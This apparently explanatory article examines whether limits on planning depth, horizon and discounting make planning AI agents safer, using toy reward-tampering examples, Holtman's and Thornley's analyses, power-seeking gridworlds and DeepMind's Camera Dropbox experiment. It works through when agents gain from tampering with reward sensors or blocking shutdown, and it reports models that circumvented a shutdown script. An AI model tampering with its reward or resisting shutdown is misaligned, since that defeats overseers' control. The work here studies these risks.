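# Limits on search depth, planning horizon and computation as safety measures for AI agents that plan

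## How a planning agent chooses actions, and which limits can be set on it

A planning agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by simulating their consequences. It runs sequences of actions through a model of its surroundings, scores the results, and carries out the start of the sequence that scores best. Such programs play chess and Go at a superhuman level and control simulated robots. Their designers can limit how many steps the simulation runs, how much of the future counts towards the score, and how much computing goes into each decision. They usually do so to save time, or because predictions about the distant future are unreliable. Some safety researchers have proposed the same limits as a safety measure, reasoning that an agent that does not look far ahead has no use for a harmful scheme that pays off late. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) specifies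 an agent limited in this way, intended for hypothetical machines with human-level general ability. Whether the reasoning holds depends a good deal on which limit is meant, because people use "horizon" for at least five different quantities.

### The working parts

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that describes an agent interacting with an environment. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

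A planning agent also has a world model, the part that predicts what follows from an action. Engineers can write it by hand, as with the rules of chess, or let the agent learn it from experience. The planner is the procedure that tries out action sequences in the world model and picks the one that scores best. Most recent planning agents also have a value function, usually learned, which estimates the total future reward obtainable from a state. In a board game, it estimates who will win from the current position.

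Holtman separates the "learning world", where the agent really acts, from the "planning world", which the agent builds anew inside its own computer at every step. The limits discussed here all apply to the planning world, so an agent that simulates only three steps ahead may still keep acting in the real world for years.

### A tampering example

A small invented environment makes the limits easier to compare. It has six states, numbered 0 to 5, and the agent starts in state 0 with two actions to choose from.

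| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | work | 1 | unchanged |
| 0 to 4 | tamper | 0 | one higher |
| 5 | either | 10 | 5 |

"Work" is the job the designers intended, and it gives a reward of 1 each time. Each "tamper" brings the agent one stage closer to controlling the sensor that reports its reward. In state 5 it controls the sensor, which then reads 10 at every step whatever the agent does. An agent that tampers from the start therefore gives up the reward for working on the first five steps and receives 10 on every step from the sixth onward.

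This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. It is multi-step reward hacking because no single action in state 0 gains anything from it. It is possible because the sensor is physical and actions can affect it. Holtman's models also place the agent's sensors and actuators inside the environment state.

### One decision, step by step

The most common way to use a world model for control is to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the first, and plan again from the new state. Engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the canonical planning algorithm. Suppose such an agent is in state 0 of the example, has a correct world model, and simulates three steps.

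1. The agent reads the current state, 0.
2. The planner lists candidate plans. With two actions and three steps there are eight of them.
3. The world model plays out each plan. Work-work-work yields rewards of 1, 1 and 1 and ends in state 0. Tamper-work-work yields 0, 1 and 1 and ends in state 1. Three tampers yield nothing and end in state 3.
4. The planner scores each plan as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃). Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the simulated rewards, γ is the discount factor (a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards), and V(s₃) is the terminal value, the score given to the last simulated state in place of everything after it.
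5. The agent carries out the first action of the best plan and drops the other two.
6. It observes the state it has actually reached and returns to the first step.

If γ is 1 and the terminal value is zero in every state, a plan's score is the number of "work" actions it contains, so the agent works. But if the value function rates state 3 far enough above state 0, the plan with three "tamper" actions scores highest, even though no three-step plan reaches state 5.

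Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) point out in *TD-MPC2* that a planner which counts only the rewards inside its simulated window finds plans that are best for that window but probably not best overall. Their system adds a learned terminal value to correct this. *HaM-World* (2026), a planner for simulated robots, also adds one and maximises the same kind of sum over six steps.

### The limits, one at a time

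Search depth is the number of successive decisions the planner simulates before it stops and scores the result. In the walk-through it was three.

The compute budget is the number of simulations, candidate plans or operations the planner may use for one decision. Depth and budget are linked because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with depth. In the tampering example there are 8 plans of three steps, 1,024 of ten steps, and over a million of twenty. A planner that cannot evaluate them all must sample, or explore only the promising ones. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes that an agent with a true model and an infinite budget could act optimally by exhaustive search, whereas real budgets are always limited.

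The two settings are nonetheless separate. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, varied them independently in one game-playing system. They set a maximum depth for the search tree, beyond which the planner stopped searching and used its value estimate. They defined the budget as the number of nodes in the tree, excluding the root. Their baseline budgets ranged from 10 simulations in a simplified Pac-Man to 150 in Go on a small board.

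A hard cutoff limits the planning horizon, which here means the stretch of future time whose outcomes affect the agent's choice at all, including through a terminal value. The agent counts rewards within the next N steps and ignores later ones. The cutoff can move forward with the agent, so that the next N steps always count, or stay at a fixed date, so that the window shrinks as the date approaches. Holtman's short-horizon agent has a moving cutoff. It plans N steps ahead at each step and acts for an unlimited number of steps. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Planning Horizon*, defines the term as how far ahead in time the agent plans, which leaves open whether the agent simulates those steps or only takes their outcomes into account. It calls an agent that looks a single step ahead "greedy" or "myopic".

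The discount factor γ gradually reduces the weight of future rewards, multiplying it by γ for each step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives in 17 steps is worth 0.84. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read γ as a belief that the interaction has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step.

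A discount factor γ is usually summarised by its effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. A γ of 0.95 gives 20 steps, 0.99 gives 100, and 0.997 gives about 333. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, 20 steps take two seconds. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, so the name can mislead. With γ at 0.99, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies beyond step 100, and a large enough reward there can outweigh everything nearer.

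Changing the cutoff or the discount factor could change the choices of even a planner with a perfect world model and unlimited computing time, because those two settings determine what the agent values and therefore which plan is best. Search depth and compute budget affect only how close the planner comes to finding the best plan. With an exact value function, a planner that simulates one step chooses as well as one that simulates a hundred.

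The exception is an agent whose terminal value is zero or absent. Its score leaves out rewards after the last simulated step, so search depth works as a hard cutoff. Holtman's agent is of this type. Its planning world ends after N steps, so N is both its search depth and its cutoff. A safety claim that holds for his agent may therefore fail for an agent that searches to the same depth but has a learned terminal value.

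### Episode length and METR's "time horizon"

An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until the task ends or the experimenters reset it. Its length is part of how they organise training or testing. It limits what the agent values only if the end of the episode is part of the problem the agent solves, as in a game with a known number of moves. Many experimenters instead stop the run at a convenient point and train the agent as if the task continued. Hansen and colleagues, for example, use fixed episode lengths but treat every task as having no end.

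METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for language models, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually one half. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon measures ability and is unrelated to any of these settings. A model can score well without containing an explicit planner, and the score does not measure how far into the future the model's choices are aimed.

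### How three families of planner use the settings

Tree search suits problems with a limited number of possible actions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of its world and then searches it with Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current state and moves down the tree. At every branch it favours actions that have scored well so far or that a learned policy gives high probability, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. When it reaches an untried action, it adds one new state to the tree, estimates that state's value with the value function, and uses the result to update the scores of the actions that led there. The agent then chooses an action at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

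MuZero's designers fixed the search budget at 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, but set no separate limit on depth. Each simulation adds one state to the search tree, so no line of play can run deeper than the number of simulations. They trained the model to predict five steps ahead, but the search can go further. The discount factor was 0.997 in Atari. In board games it was 1 and only the final result earned a reward, so the planning horizon was the whole game even when the search was shallow.

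Robots rarely have a short list of possible actions, since a joint can turn by any amount, so their planners usually sample. TD-MPC2 draws 512 candidate sequences of three actions each, 24 of them from a learned policy. It scores each sequence in its world model, adding an estimated value for what follows the last action, then shifts its sampling towards the 64 best and draws again. After six rounds, or eight for bodies with many joints, it carries out one action. It starts the next decision from the previous solution, shifted forward one step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s.

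TD-MPC2 also shows how much horizons can differ within one system. Hansen and colleagues set the discount factor γ so that the effective horizon is one fifth of the episode length, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. In a standard set of simulated-robot tasks, an episode has 500 decisions, so γ is 0.99 and the effective horizon is 100 steps, but the planner simulates only three steps.

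Dreamer plans in advance, which Hamrick and colleagues call background planning. MuZero and TD-MPC2 instead plan when they act, which is decision-time planning. In DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the world model generates imagined sequences with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. A value function, called the critic, estimates the rewards beyond them, and a policy network learns from the result. When the agent acts, the policy network picks the action without any lookahead. A cap on search at decision time would therefore have no effect, although the agent learned its policy from simulated futures. Its successor Dreamer 4 also learns inside a world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that it obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task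 that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

| System and task | Steps simulated | Budget per decision | Effective horizon | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | not fixed, at most 50 | 50 simulations | about 333 steps | up to 27,000 decisions |
| MuZero, board games | not fixed, at most 800 | 800 simulations | whole game | whole game |
| TD-MPC2, standard robot tasks | 3 | roughly 3,000 to 4,000 candidate plans | 100 steps | 500 decisions |
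| DreamerV3 | 16, in training only | one pass through the policy network | about 333 steps | varies by task |

These depths are defaults, which users change. *HaM-World*, for example, lists a depth of 5 for TD-MPC2 and 8 for DreamerV3 in its comparisons, while the systems' own papers give 3 and 16. With either set of depths, the effective horizon is many times longer than the agent's simulation, so the value function has to estimate the rewards that come after the simulated steps.

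## Why a short planning horizon might remove the motive for harmful long-term plans

The case for a short horizon is easiest to follow without the learned value function. A planner with a correct world model that gives its last simulated state a terminal value of zero would have a cutoff equal to its search depth of N steps. The argument is that such an agent has no use for harmful long-term plans.

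1. Gaining resources, resisting shutdown and disabling oversight all cost an agent reward now and bring in more reward later.
2. The planner gives no weight to anything that happens after step N.
3. If the extra reward arrives only after step N, the planner counts the cost without the gain, so it chooses a different plan.

Suppose an agent plans N steps ahead and considers a scheme that takes k steps to carry out. During those k steps it earns c less reward per step than it would from honest work, and afterwards it earns g more per step. If N is k or less, the scheme changes the plan's score by −cN, which is negative however large g is. If N is greater than k, the change is g(N−k) − ck, which is positive once N exceeds k(1 + c/g).

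The result covers only harm that the agent chooses as a means to reward, not harm that is a side effect of its ordinary work. It also requires c to be above zero. If c is zero, a planner with a short cutoff gives the scheme the same score as honest work, and its choice between them depends on the programmer's rule for breaking ties.

### Whether the benefits arrive late

The idea that an agent might behave dangerously now for a later benefit comes from a wider argument about AI risk. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. Bostrom reasons that an agent whose final goals concern the future will often have later chances to advance them, so it has a reason to survive. An agent that cares about nothing after step N has no such reason to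 survive past step N.

Philosophers dispute how widely the instrumental convergence thesis applies. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several final goals at once, some of which, like respect for human preferences, could conflict with self-preservation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown, unless the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a well-known set of theorems on power-seeking by optimal agents. If these critics are right, there are fewer harmful motives for a short horizon to remove. The argument for a short horizon still holds, because it only requires that the benefits of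 power or self-preservation come late in the cases where the motive exists.

A short planning horizon may not remove the motive to resist shutdown, because resisting can increase an agent's reward within a few steps. Suppose an agent plans over N steps, including the current one, and gets a reward of 1 per step. A person will switch it off after the current step unless it gives up that step's reward to stop them. Allowing the shutdown gives the agent a total of 1, while blocking it gives 0 now and 1 on each of the remaining N−1 steps, so blocking scores higher whenever N is 3 or more.

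If the cutoff moves forward with the agent, it postpones the motive to block a shutdown but doesn't remove it, even when the shutdown is announced long in advance. At step 10, a planner with a cutoff of 5 steps has no reason to block a shutdown due after step 20, because the shutdown is beyond its cutoff. At step 20, it can earn 4 by blocking the switch but only 1 by complying.

An experiment with language models, recounted by Thorstad, also involved a short delay. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time, though they stood to gain only the chance to finish the list. These models have no explicit planning cutoff to shorten, so the experiment provides little evidence about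 planners as such. The results may also reflect confusion about the instructions, since a DeepMind team found that three leading models stopped resisting once told exactly how to shut themselves down.

Large-scale acquisition of resources looks more like a true investment, because the agent has to build something up before it can use it. A short horizon could prevent such acquisition or limit how long the agent keeps the resources. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that myopic agents are more likely to give up a kind of power once they have finished with it, whereas agents with long-term aims are more likely to keep it for a very long time.

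### A cutoff and a discount in the tampering example

The argument depends on the planner giving no weight to the distant future. This is true by definition if its designers set a hard cutoff, but a discount factor below 1 only shrinks the weight of later rewards.

The six-state tampering environment shows how much the planning horizon matters. Honest work earns 1 per step, while tampering earns nothing for five steps, after which the sensor reads 10 on every step.

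With a cutoff of N steps, working throughout scores N. Tampering from the start scores 0 if N is 5 or less, and 10(N−5) if it is more. The planner therefore prefers work at N = 5, by 5 to 0, and tampering at N = 6, by 10 to 6. Raising the large reading from 10 to a million does not change the choice at N = 5, because the agent would first receive it on the sixth step, which the planner does not count. The agent also keeps choosing work at later decisions, because it stays in state 0, where the first large reading is always more than five steps away.

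With a discount factor γ and no cutoff, working forever is worth 1/(1−γ). Tampering is worth 10γ⁵/(1−γ), since the large readings start only after five steps. The agent therefore tampers when 10γ⁵ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.63. If the prize is P per step, the condition becomes Pγ⁵ > 1, so for any γ above zero, a large enough P makes the agent tamper.

| Sensor reading after takeover | Shortest cutoff at which the agent tampers | γ above which it tampers | Effective horizon at that γ |
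|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 steps | 0.87 | 7.7 steps |
| 10 | 6 steps | 0.63 | 2.7 steps |
| 1,000 | 6 steps | 0.25 | 1.3 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 6 steps | 0.063 | 1.1 steps |

The last column shows that an effective horizon can be a misleading measure of safety. An agent with an effective horizon of 2.8 steps will carry out a scheme that earns nothing for five steps if the prize is 10. At a γ of 0.99, which is common in practice, a prize of 1.06 is enough.

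Very large rewards are a realistic concern when the reward is a number in a computer. Holtman points out that an agent which tampers with its own reward signal might set it to something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which would make tampering attractive even with a 1 per cent chance of success. He proposes capping the reward at a constant M, a high estimate of what the agent could earn without tampering. The cap limits the gain from tampering but doesn't change the amount of work lost. In the six-state environment, a cap of 10 together with a γ of 0.6 would rule out tampering. With a γ of 0.99, the cap would have to be about 1.05, barely above the reward for working without tampering. Discounting can therefore rule out tampering only if something else limits the reward from it and the designers know roughly what the agent could earn without it.

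One weakness of the cutoff is that its guarantee depends on where the agent starts. If an agent with a cutoff of 5 is in state 1, perhaps because it took a random action while exploring, it is one step closer to the large reading. Four more "tamper" actions and one large reading score 10, against 5 for working, so the agent now tampers. In state 4, even a cutoff of 2 is too long. Only a cutoff of 1 keeps the agent working in every state from 0 to 4. To rely on a longer cutoff, a designer would have to know how many steps separate the agent from the nearest exploit, and keep that distance from shrinking.

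### Holtman's short-horizon agent

Holtman gives the most precise version of the argument. His short time horizon agent simulates a planning world of N steps, finds the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards in that world, and takes the action that policy recommends for the current state. Because the sum is finite, the discount factor γ can be 1, in which case the N-step cutoff is the only limit on how far ahead the agent plans.

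He classes this as counterfactual planning, in which the designers deliberately make the planning world differ from the real one. Here, the planning world ends early. He claims that the design has three safety benefits.

- The agent will never start a long-term plan in which it invests in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps. People who oversee it can then foresee bad outcomes more easily.
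- A safe enough reward function is easier to write. If the function takes the wrong view of events that can only happen in the far future, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety.
- The agent has a weakness that its human opponents could exploit in an all-out fight.

The claim about long-term plans follows from the algebra above, where "invests" means giving up reward within the planning window. It would fail for an agent with a learned value function. The horizon is also measured in steps, so it does little to limit elapsed time if a planner treats many small actions as one step. The claim about reward functions holds to the extent that nobody has to decide how a machine should rank outcomes decades away, which makes the reward easier to design. But the designers still have to get the reward right for everything that can happen within N steps.

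An agent that plans only five steps ahead does nothing to prevent a shutdown that is more than five steps away. If people can start the shutdown early and make it irreversible before the last five steps, the agent will resist too late. But the short horizon doesn't help them if the agent can still block the shutdown at the last step.

In an online summary of the paper, Holtman calls the safety features available from myopia "somewhat underwhelming" and promises more interesting ones. For shutdown, he uses a separate device, a stop button that works in the real world but has no effect in the planning world. The agent plans as though pressing the button would not stop it, so it has no direct incentive to protect itself from being switched off. Another interlock stops the agent after a set number of real steps, in case the people overseeing it become unable to act. An agent with an unlimited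 planning horizon could have both safeguards.

He also notes that the short cutoff is trivial to implement in a simple planner with a world model but harder in Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of one long-run value for each state and action. Q-learning needs a more complicated table and changes deep inside the algorithm.

### A fixed deadline

A contributor to an AI safety forum proposed a different kind of short horizon, worried that a superhuman agent with a badly specified reward would pursue it indefinitely. The designers would instead tell the agent to maximise the expected balance of a bank account for one day, and then to maximise the probability of shutting itself down. A consensus of satellites or deep-space probes would determine when the day was over. The contributor accepted that the agent might do a lot of damage in that time, but expected the damage to be limited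 because gaining capabilities and avoiding shutdown would be much less useful to it. Even if the agent hid copies of itself, they would have no reason to pursue the bank balance after the deadline.

Unlike a moving cutoff, a fixed deadline gets closer as the agent runs, so the agent never gains new reasons to keep running. But early in a day-long run, it still has almost the whole day's reward to lose if it is switched off. At ten decisions a second, a day contains 864,000 steps, so a planner that can block an off-switch in one step has a strong reason to do so in the first minute.

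One objection to the proposal is that it does not describe a limited-horizon agent. The instruction to maximise the probability of shutdown gives the agent a goal for the time after the deadline, and that goal has no end date. An agent that pursued this goal seriously might try to ensure that nobody could ever restart it. An agent that ignored everything after the deadline would avoid this problem, but it would be indifferent to whether it stopped.

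In another reply, a commenter doubted that shortening the horizon makes an agent steadily safer. If an agent's goals are exactly right, a long horizon is best, and shortening it at first makes things worse because the agent becomes willing to destroy valuable resources for short-term gains. At some point the trend reverses, and the agent becomes too short-sighted to do much harm. That point depends on the agent's abilities. A very capable agent might cause great damage within hours, and the commenter considered even a horizon of seconds risky. On this view, a designer cannot choose a safe horizon without first measuring the agent's abilities.

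*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions that an AI could also find ways to stop and start its internal clock. The satellites and probes look like a precaution against this, but they work only if the agent cannot interfere with their signals.

### How the horizon changes which states are worth reaching

If a short horizon weakens the motive to gain power, it should also change which situations an agent finds useful. Researchers have examined this in gridworlds, small simulated mazes in which an agent moves from cell to cell, using a measure called POWER that Alex Turner and colleagues had defined:

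POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an agent starting there would collect if it acted optimally. E is the average over many randomly drawn reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) so that a state's own reward doesn't count toward its POWER, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 0 or 1. A state has high POWER if it is a good starting point for most goals.

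The researchers drew the reward for each cell independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, calculated the optimal behaviour for each draw, and averaged the results. They repeated this for values of γ from 0.01 to 0.99. In one maze at γ = 0.01, all the junctions had roughly the same high POWER, corridors had less and dead ends had the least. At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre. A larger maze of 220 cells showed the same pattern.

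The formula explains both results. When γ is close to 0, POWER is almost the same as the expected reward of the best cell within one move. If an agent has m cells to choose from and their rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best is worth m/(m+1) on average. A dead end offers two options, staying put or going back, so its POWER is about 0.67. A junction with three exits offers four, so its POWER is about 0.80, wherever it lies in the maze. When γ is close to 1, the agent loses little by walking to the best cell in the whole maze and staying there. Differences in POWER between starting points then come from the length of the walk, which is shortest on average from the centre.

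A few places are valuable to a far-sighted agent whatever its goal. The researchers suggested that several such agents sharing a maze might compete for those places, but added that single-agent experiments could not establish this. A short-sighted agent still prefers to have options, but it can find them at the nearest junction.

The experiments measured the value of states and did not test whether an agent would misbehave. The mazes contained no overseer, no off-switch and no action that could harm anyone. The experiments also averaged over random goals, while a real agent has particular ones. The results support the idea that the incentive to reach a few powerful positions grows with the planning horizon, but they do not show what an agent would do to reach one.

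### Patience and the price of staying switched on

Thornley (2024) uses a theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* to argue that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate its shutdown button. Manipulation includes causing a press as well as preventing one.

Thornley represents an agent's future as a list of utilities, one for each step, where a utility is a number for how well the agent achieves its goals at that step. If someone presses the button, the list ends in "shutdown". The theorem assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

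- Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- It is indifferent between two futures that have the same utilities at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- For any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.

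Let **a**, **b** and **c** be sequences of utilities, possibly empty, let i be the utility at an earlier step and j the utility at a later one, and let e be a positive amount. The agent is patient about a particular trade, with multipliers k and l, if both of these hold:

1. It prefers ⟨**a**, i−e, **b**, j+ke, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩. It gives up e early to gain ke later.
2. It prefers ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i+e, **b**, j−le, **c**⟩. It declines an extra e early that would cost it le later.

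The theorem states that, for every set of values for which both hold, the agent has at least one of these preferences:

1. It prefers ⟨**a**, i−e, **b**, j+ke, **c**⟩ to ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩.
2. It prefers ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩ to ⟨**a**, i+e, **b**, j−le, **c**⟩.

An agent that prefers ⟨**a**, i−e, **b**, j+ke, **c**⟩ would give up e early to avoid a later shutdown, and one that prefers ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩ would give up e early to cause one. More patient agents accept smaller values of k and l, so they will give up a larger e for the same later gain or loss.

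Suppose the agent would rather continue with ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩ than shut down. Because the agent is patient, it likes the version with an early loss and a later gain even better, so by transitivity it prefers that version to shutdown. If it would rather shut down than continue, the same reasoning shows that it will forgo early utility to be shut down. If it is indifferent, both conclusions hold.

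Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. To be very useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If the agent is also indifferent to having a step with no discoveries before shutdown, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step and find 101 instead. With ordinary discounting, any γ above about 0.5 produces this preference, and so does any cutoff of two steps or more.

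The theorem concerns an agent's preferences between futures. To act on those preferences, the agent must also have an action available that would bring about the future it prefers, and know about that action. The theorem does not show that such actions are common, but it does show that a useful agent cannot be relied on to leave the button alone merely because interfering takes time and effort.

Thornley considers it promising to make agents impatient by training them on rewards that shrink with delay, but he sees drawbacks at every level of patience. An agent with no patience would maximise utility only at the next step, and he expects that it would look to people as if it were "flailing wildly". Each increase in patience makes the agent more useful but also makes it willing to sacrifice more to control the shutdown button. He leaves open whether people can ensure that interfering with the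 button always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

The simple agent earns a reward of 1 per step and faces a shutdown after the current one. With a cutoff of N steps, it will give up as much as N−1 in reward to stay on. With a discount factor γ and no cutoff, it will give up as much as γ/(1−γ). A cutoff of 100 steps and a γ of 0.99 each give a maximum of 99, so in either case its designers would have to ensure that every way of blocking the switch reduces its reward by more than 99. Thornley lists some of the ways they would have to cover, including misleading arguments, threats, decoy buttons and help from other agents.

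## Exploits that fit inside a short horizon, and damage that falls beyond it

A hard cutoff on the planning horizon removes the incentive for a harmful scheme only if the scheme's reward would come after the cutoff. Some exploits produce their reward sooner, and an agent can come across a longer one that is already half finished. The cutoff also makes the planner ignore damage that comes after it, just as it ignores later rewards.

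### The Camera Dropbox experiment

In *MONA*, a paper on training short-sighted agents, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how the length of the horizon affects a multi-step exploit. They used a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera registers a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push in both boxes.

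Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the steps subtract at most 0.5 in total. An episode with two boxes in the hole therefore scores at least 1.5, while an episode with one scores less than 1. An agent that maximizes its total reward over the episode does best by blocking the camera, although blocking it earns no reward in itself.

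The researchers computed the agent's behaviour by value iteration, a method that works backwards from the end of the planning window. They set the value V of every state to zero and then updated all the values repeatedly:

V(s) ← max over actions a of E[r(s, a) + V(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over chance events. After M updates, V is the most reward the agent can collect in M steps. The researchers varied M from 1 to 50 and had the agent act on the resulting values.

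This makes the agent equivalent to a planner that has a correct world model, searches every plan of M steps, and gives the last state a terminal value of zero. Its exploits cannot come from errors in the world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyses that separate problem.

If M is too small for any box to reach the hole within M steps, every plan earns −0.01 per step, so the planner has no reason to prefer one plan to another. The researchers therefore added a guidance signal to the reward, standing in for an overseer who rates how promising each action is. They solved the gridworld for the reward they really wanted, which is 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, and used the resulting policy's value function as the guidance. To imitate a less reliable overseer, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.9, the last of which is almost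 as large as the reward for a box.

With exact guidance and a horizon M of 1, the agent pushed one box into the hole and did not block the camera. As M increased, it became more likely to block the camera and push in both boxes. With noisy guidance and a small M, it often failed to push in any box, and it needed a longer horizon to make up for the noise. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without reward hacking.

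The researchers also changed other parts of the set-up.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No guidance at all | The agent needs a longer horizon to solve the task, but avoids the exploit better than with very noisy guidance |
| Larger grid | The task and the exploit both need a longer horizon |
| Two or three boxes needed to block the camera | The agent still avoids the exploit at longer horizons |

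The comparison between no guidance and very noisy guidance suggests that bad guidance can be worse than none, presumably because random errors give high ratings to some states on the way to the exploit. The last row matters most to a designer choosing a cutoff, since the longest safe horizon depends on the length of the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues note that in practice nobody will know this length and designers will have to estimate it conservatively.

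The DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment with a neural network trained by PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from their released data. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. One-step training with exact guidance led to no reward hacking and to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. In another test, the DeepMind researchers started with a network that always blocked the camera. One-step training removed this habit in about as many training steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

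The short horizon does not fully explain these results, because the researchers derived the exact guidance from a policy that solves the task perfectly, so the guidance already contains the solution. Heath replaced it with guidance a model had learned from examples. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. His runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have produced more of the intended behaviour, more of the exploit, or both.

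### Exploits reached by accident

A longer horizon generally brings more reward and more opportunity for reward hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that neither trend is certain. In their example, an agent chooses once between an upper and a lower path, each three steps long. An agent that counts only the first step's reward takes the upper path and ends with a total reward of 91, while one that counts the first two takes the lower path and ends with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower would produce this pattern.

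| Steps counted | Score of upper path | Score of lower path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | lower |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | upper |

Shortening the horizon from three steps to two changes the outcome from best to worst, and shortening it again restores the best outcome. A designer therefore cannot assume that an agent that behaves well at one horizon will behave well at every shorter one.

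They also caution that an agent looking M steps ahead can still carry out an exploit longer than M steps if the set-up scores well for some other reason. Once the set-up is in place, the remaining steps may fit inside the horizon. In Camera Dropbox, a box in the bottom row can block the camera whether or not the agent put it there for that purpose.

The six-state tampering environment shows the same thing. An agent with a cutoff of 5 steps works in state 0 but tampers when it is closer to the sensor. In state 2, three "tamper" actions take it to state 5, and the remaining two steps bring readings of 10 each, so tampering scores 20, compared with 5 for working.

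The agent might get that far because the early stages are useful. Suppose the first "tamper" action also improves the agent's tools, so that work scores 1.5 per step from state 1 onward. From state 0, one "tamper" followed by four steps of work scores 6, against 5 for working throughout. The agent takes that first action to work better, while the large readings are still beyond its cutoff. From state 1, four more "tamper" actions and one reading of 10 score 10, against 7.5 for five steps of work, so the agent now deliberately tampers with the sensor to get the large reading.

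Random actions can have the same effect, but more slowly. In the original environment, no action moves the agent to a lower state, so mistakes add up. An agent with a cutoff of 5 starts tampering on purpose after one accidental "tamper", and an agent with a cutoff of 3 does so after three. An agent with a cutoff of 1 never tampers on purpose, but five accidents still put it in control of the sensor. If exploration or a faulty motor causes one accidental "tamper" every 200 steps on average, the agents reach these points after about 200, 600 and 1,000 steps. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. If the effects of tampering wore off quickly, the accidents would not add up in this way.

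Farquhar and colleagues consider an exploit found by accident much less dangerous than one the agent is optimised to find. They think it highly unlikely that short-sighted agents would stumble on the long exploits that matter in the real world. This is plausible when an exploit needs an exact sequence of otherwise pointless actions, but less convincing when the early steps also help with the assigned task, as gaining extra permissions, money or computing power often would.

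### A simulated robot that falls over

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that no cutoff prevents an exploit that takes one action. In robotics, a horizon of a second or less is long enough for some exploits. *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (Meser, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) tested receding-horizon planners on tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for a simulated humanoid robot. The planner looked 1 second ahead for pushing a box to a target and 0.35 seconds ahead for walking or standing.

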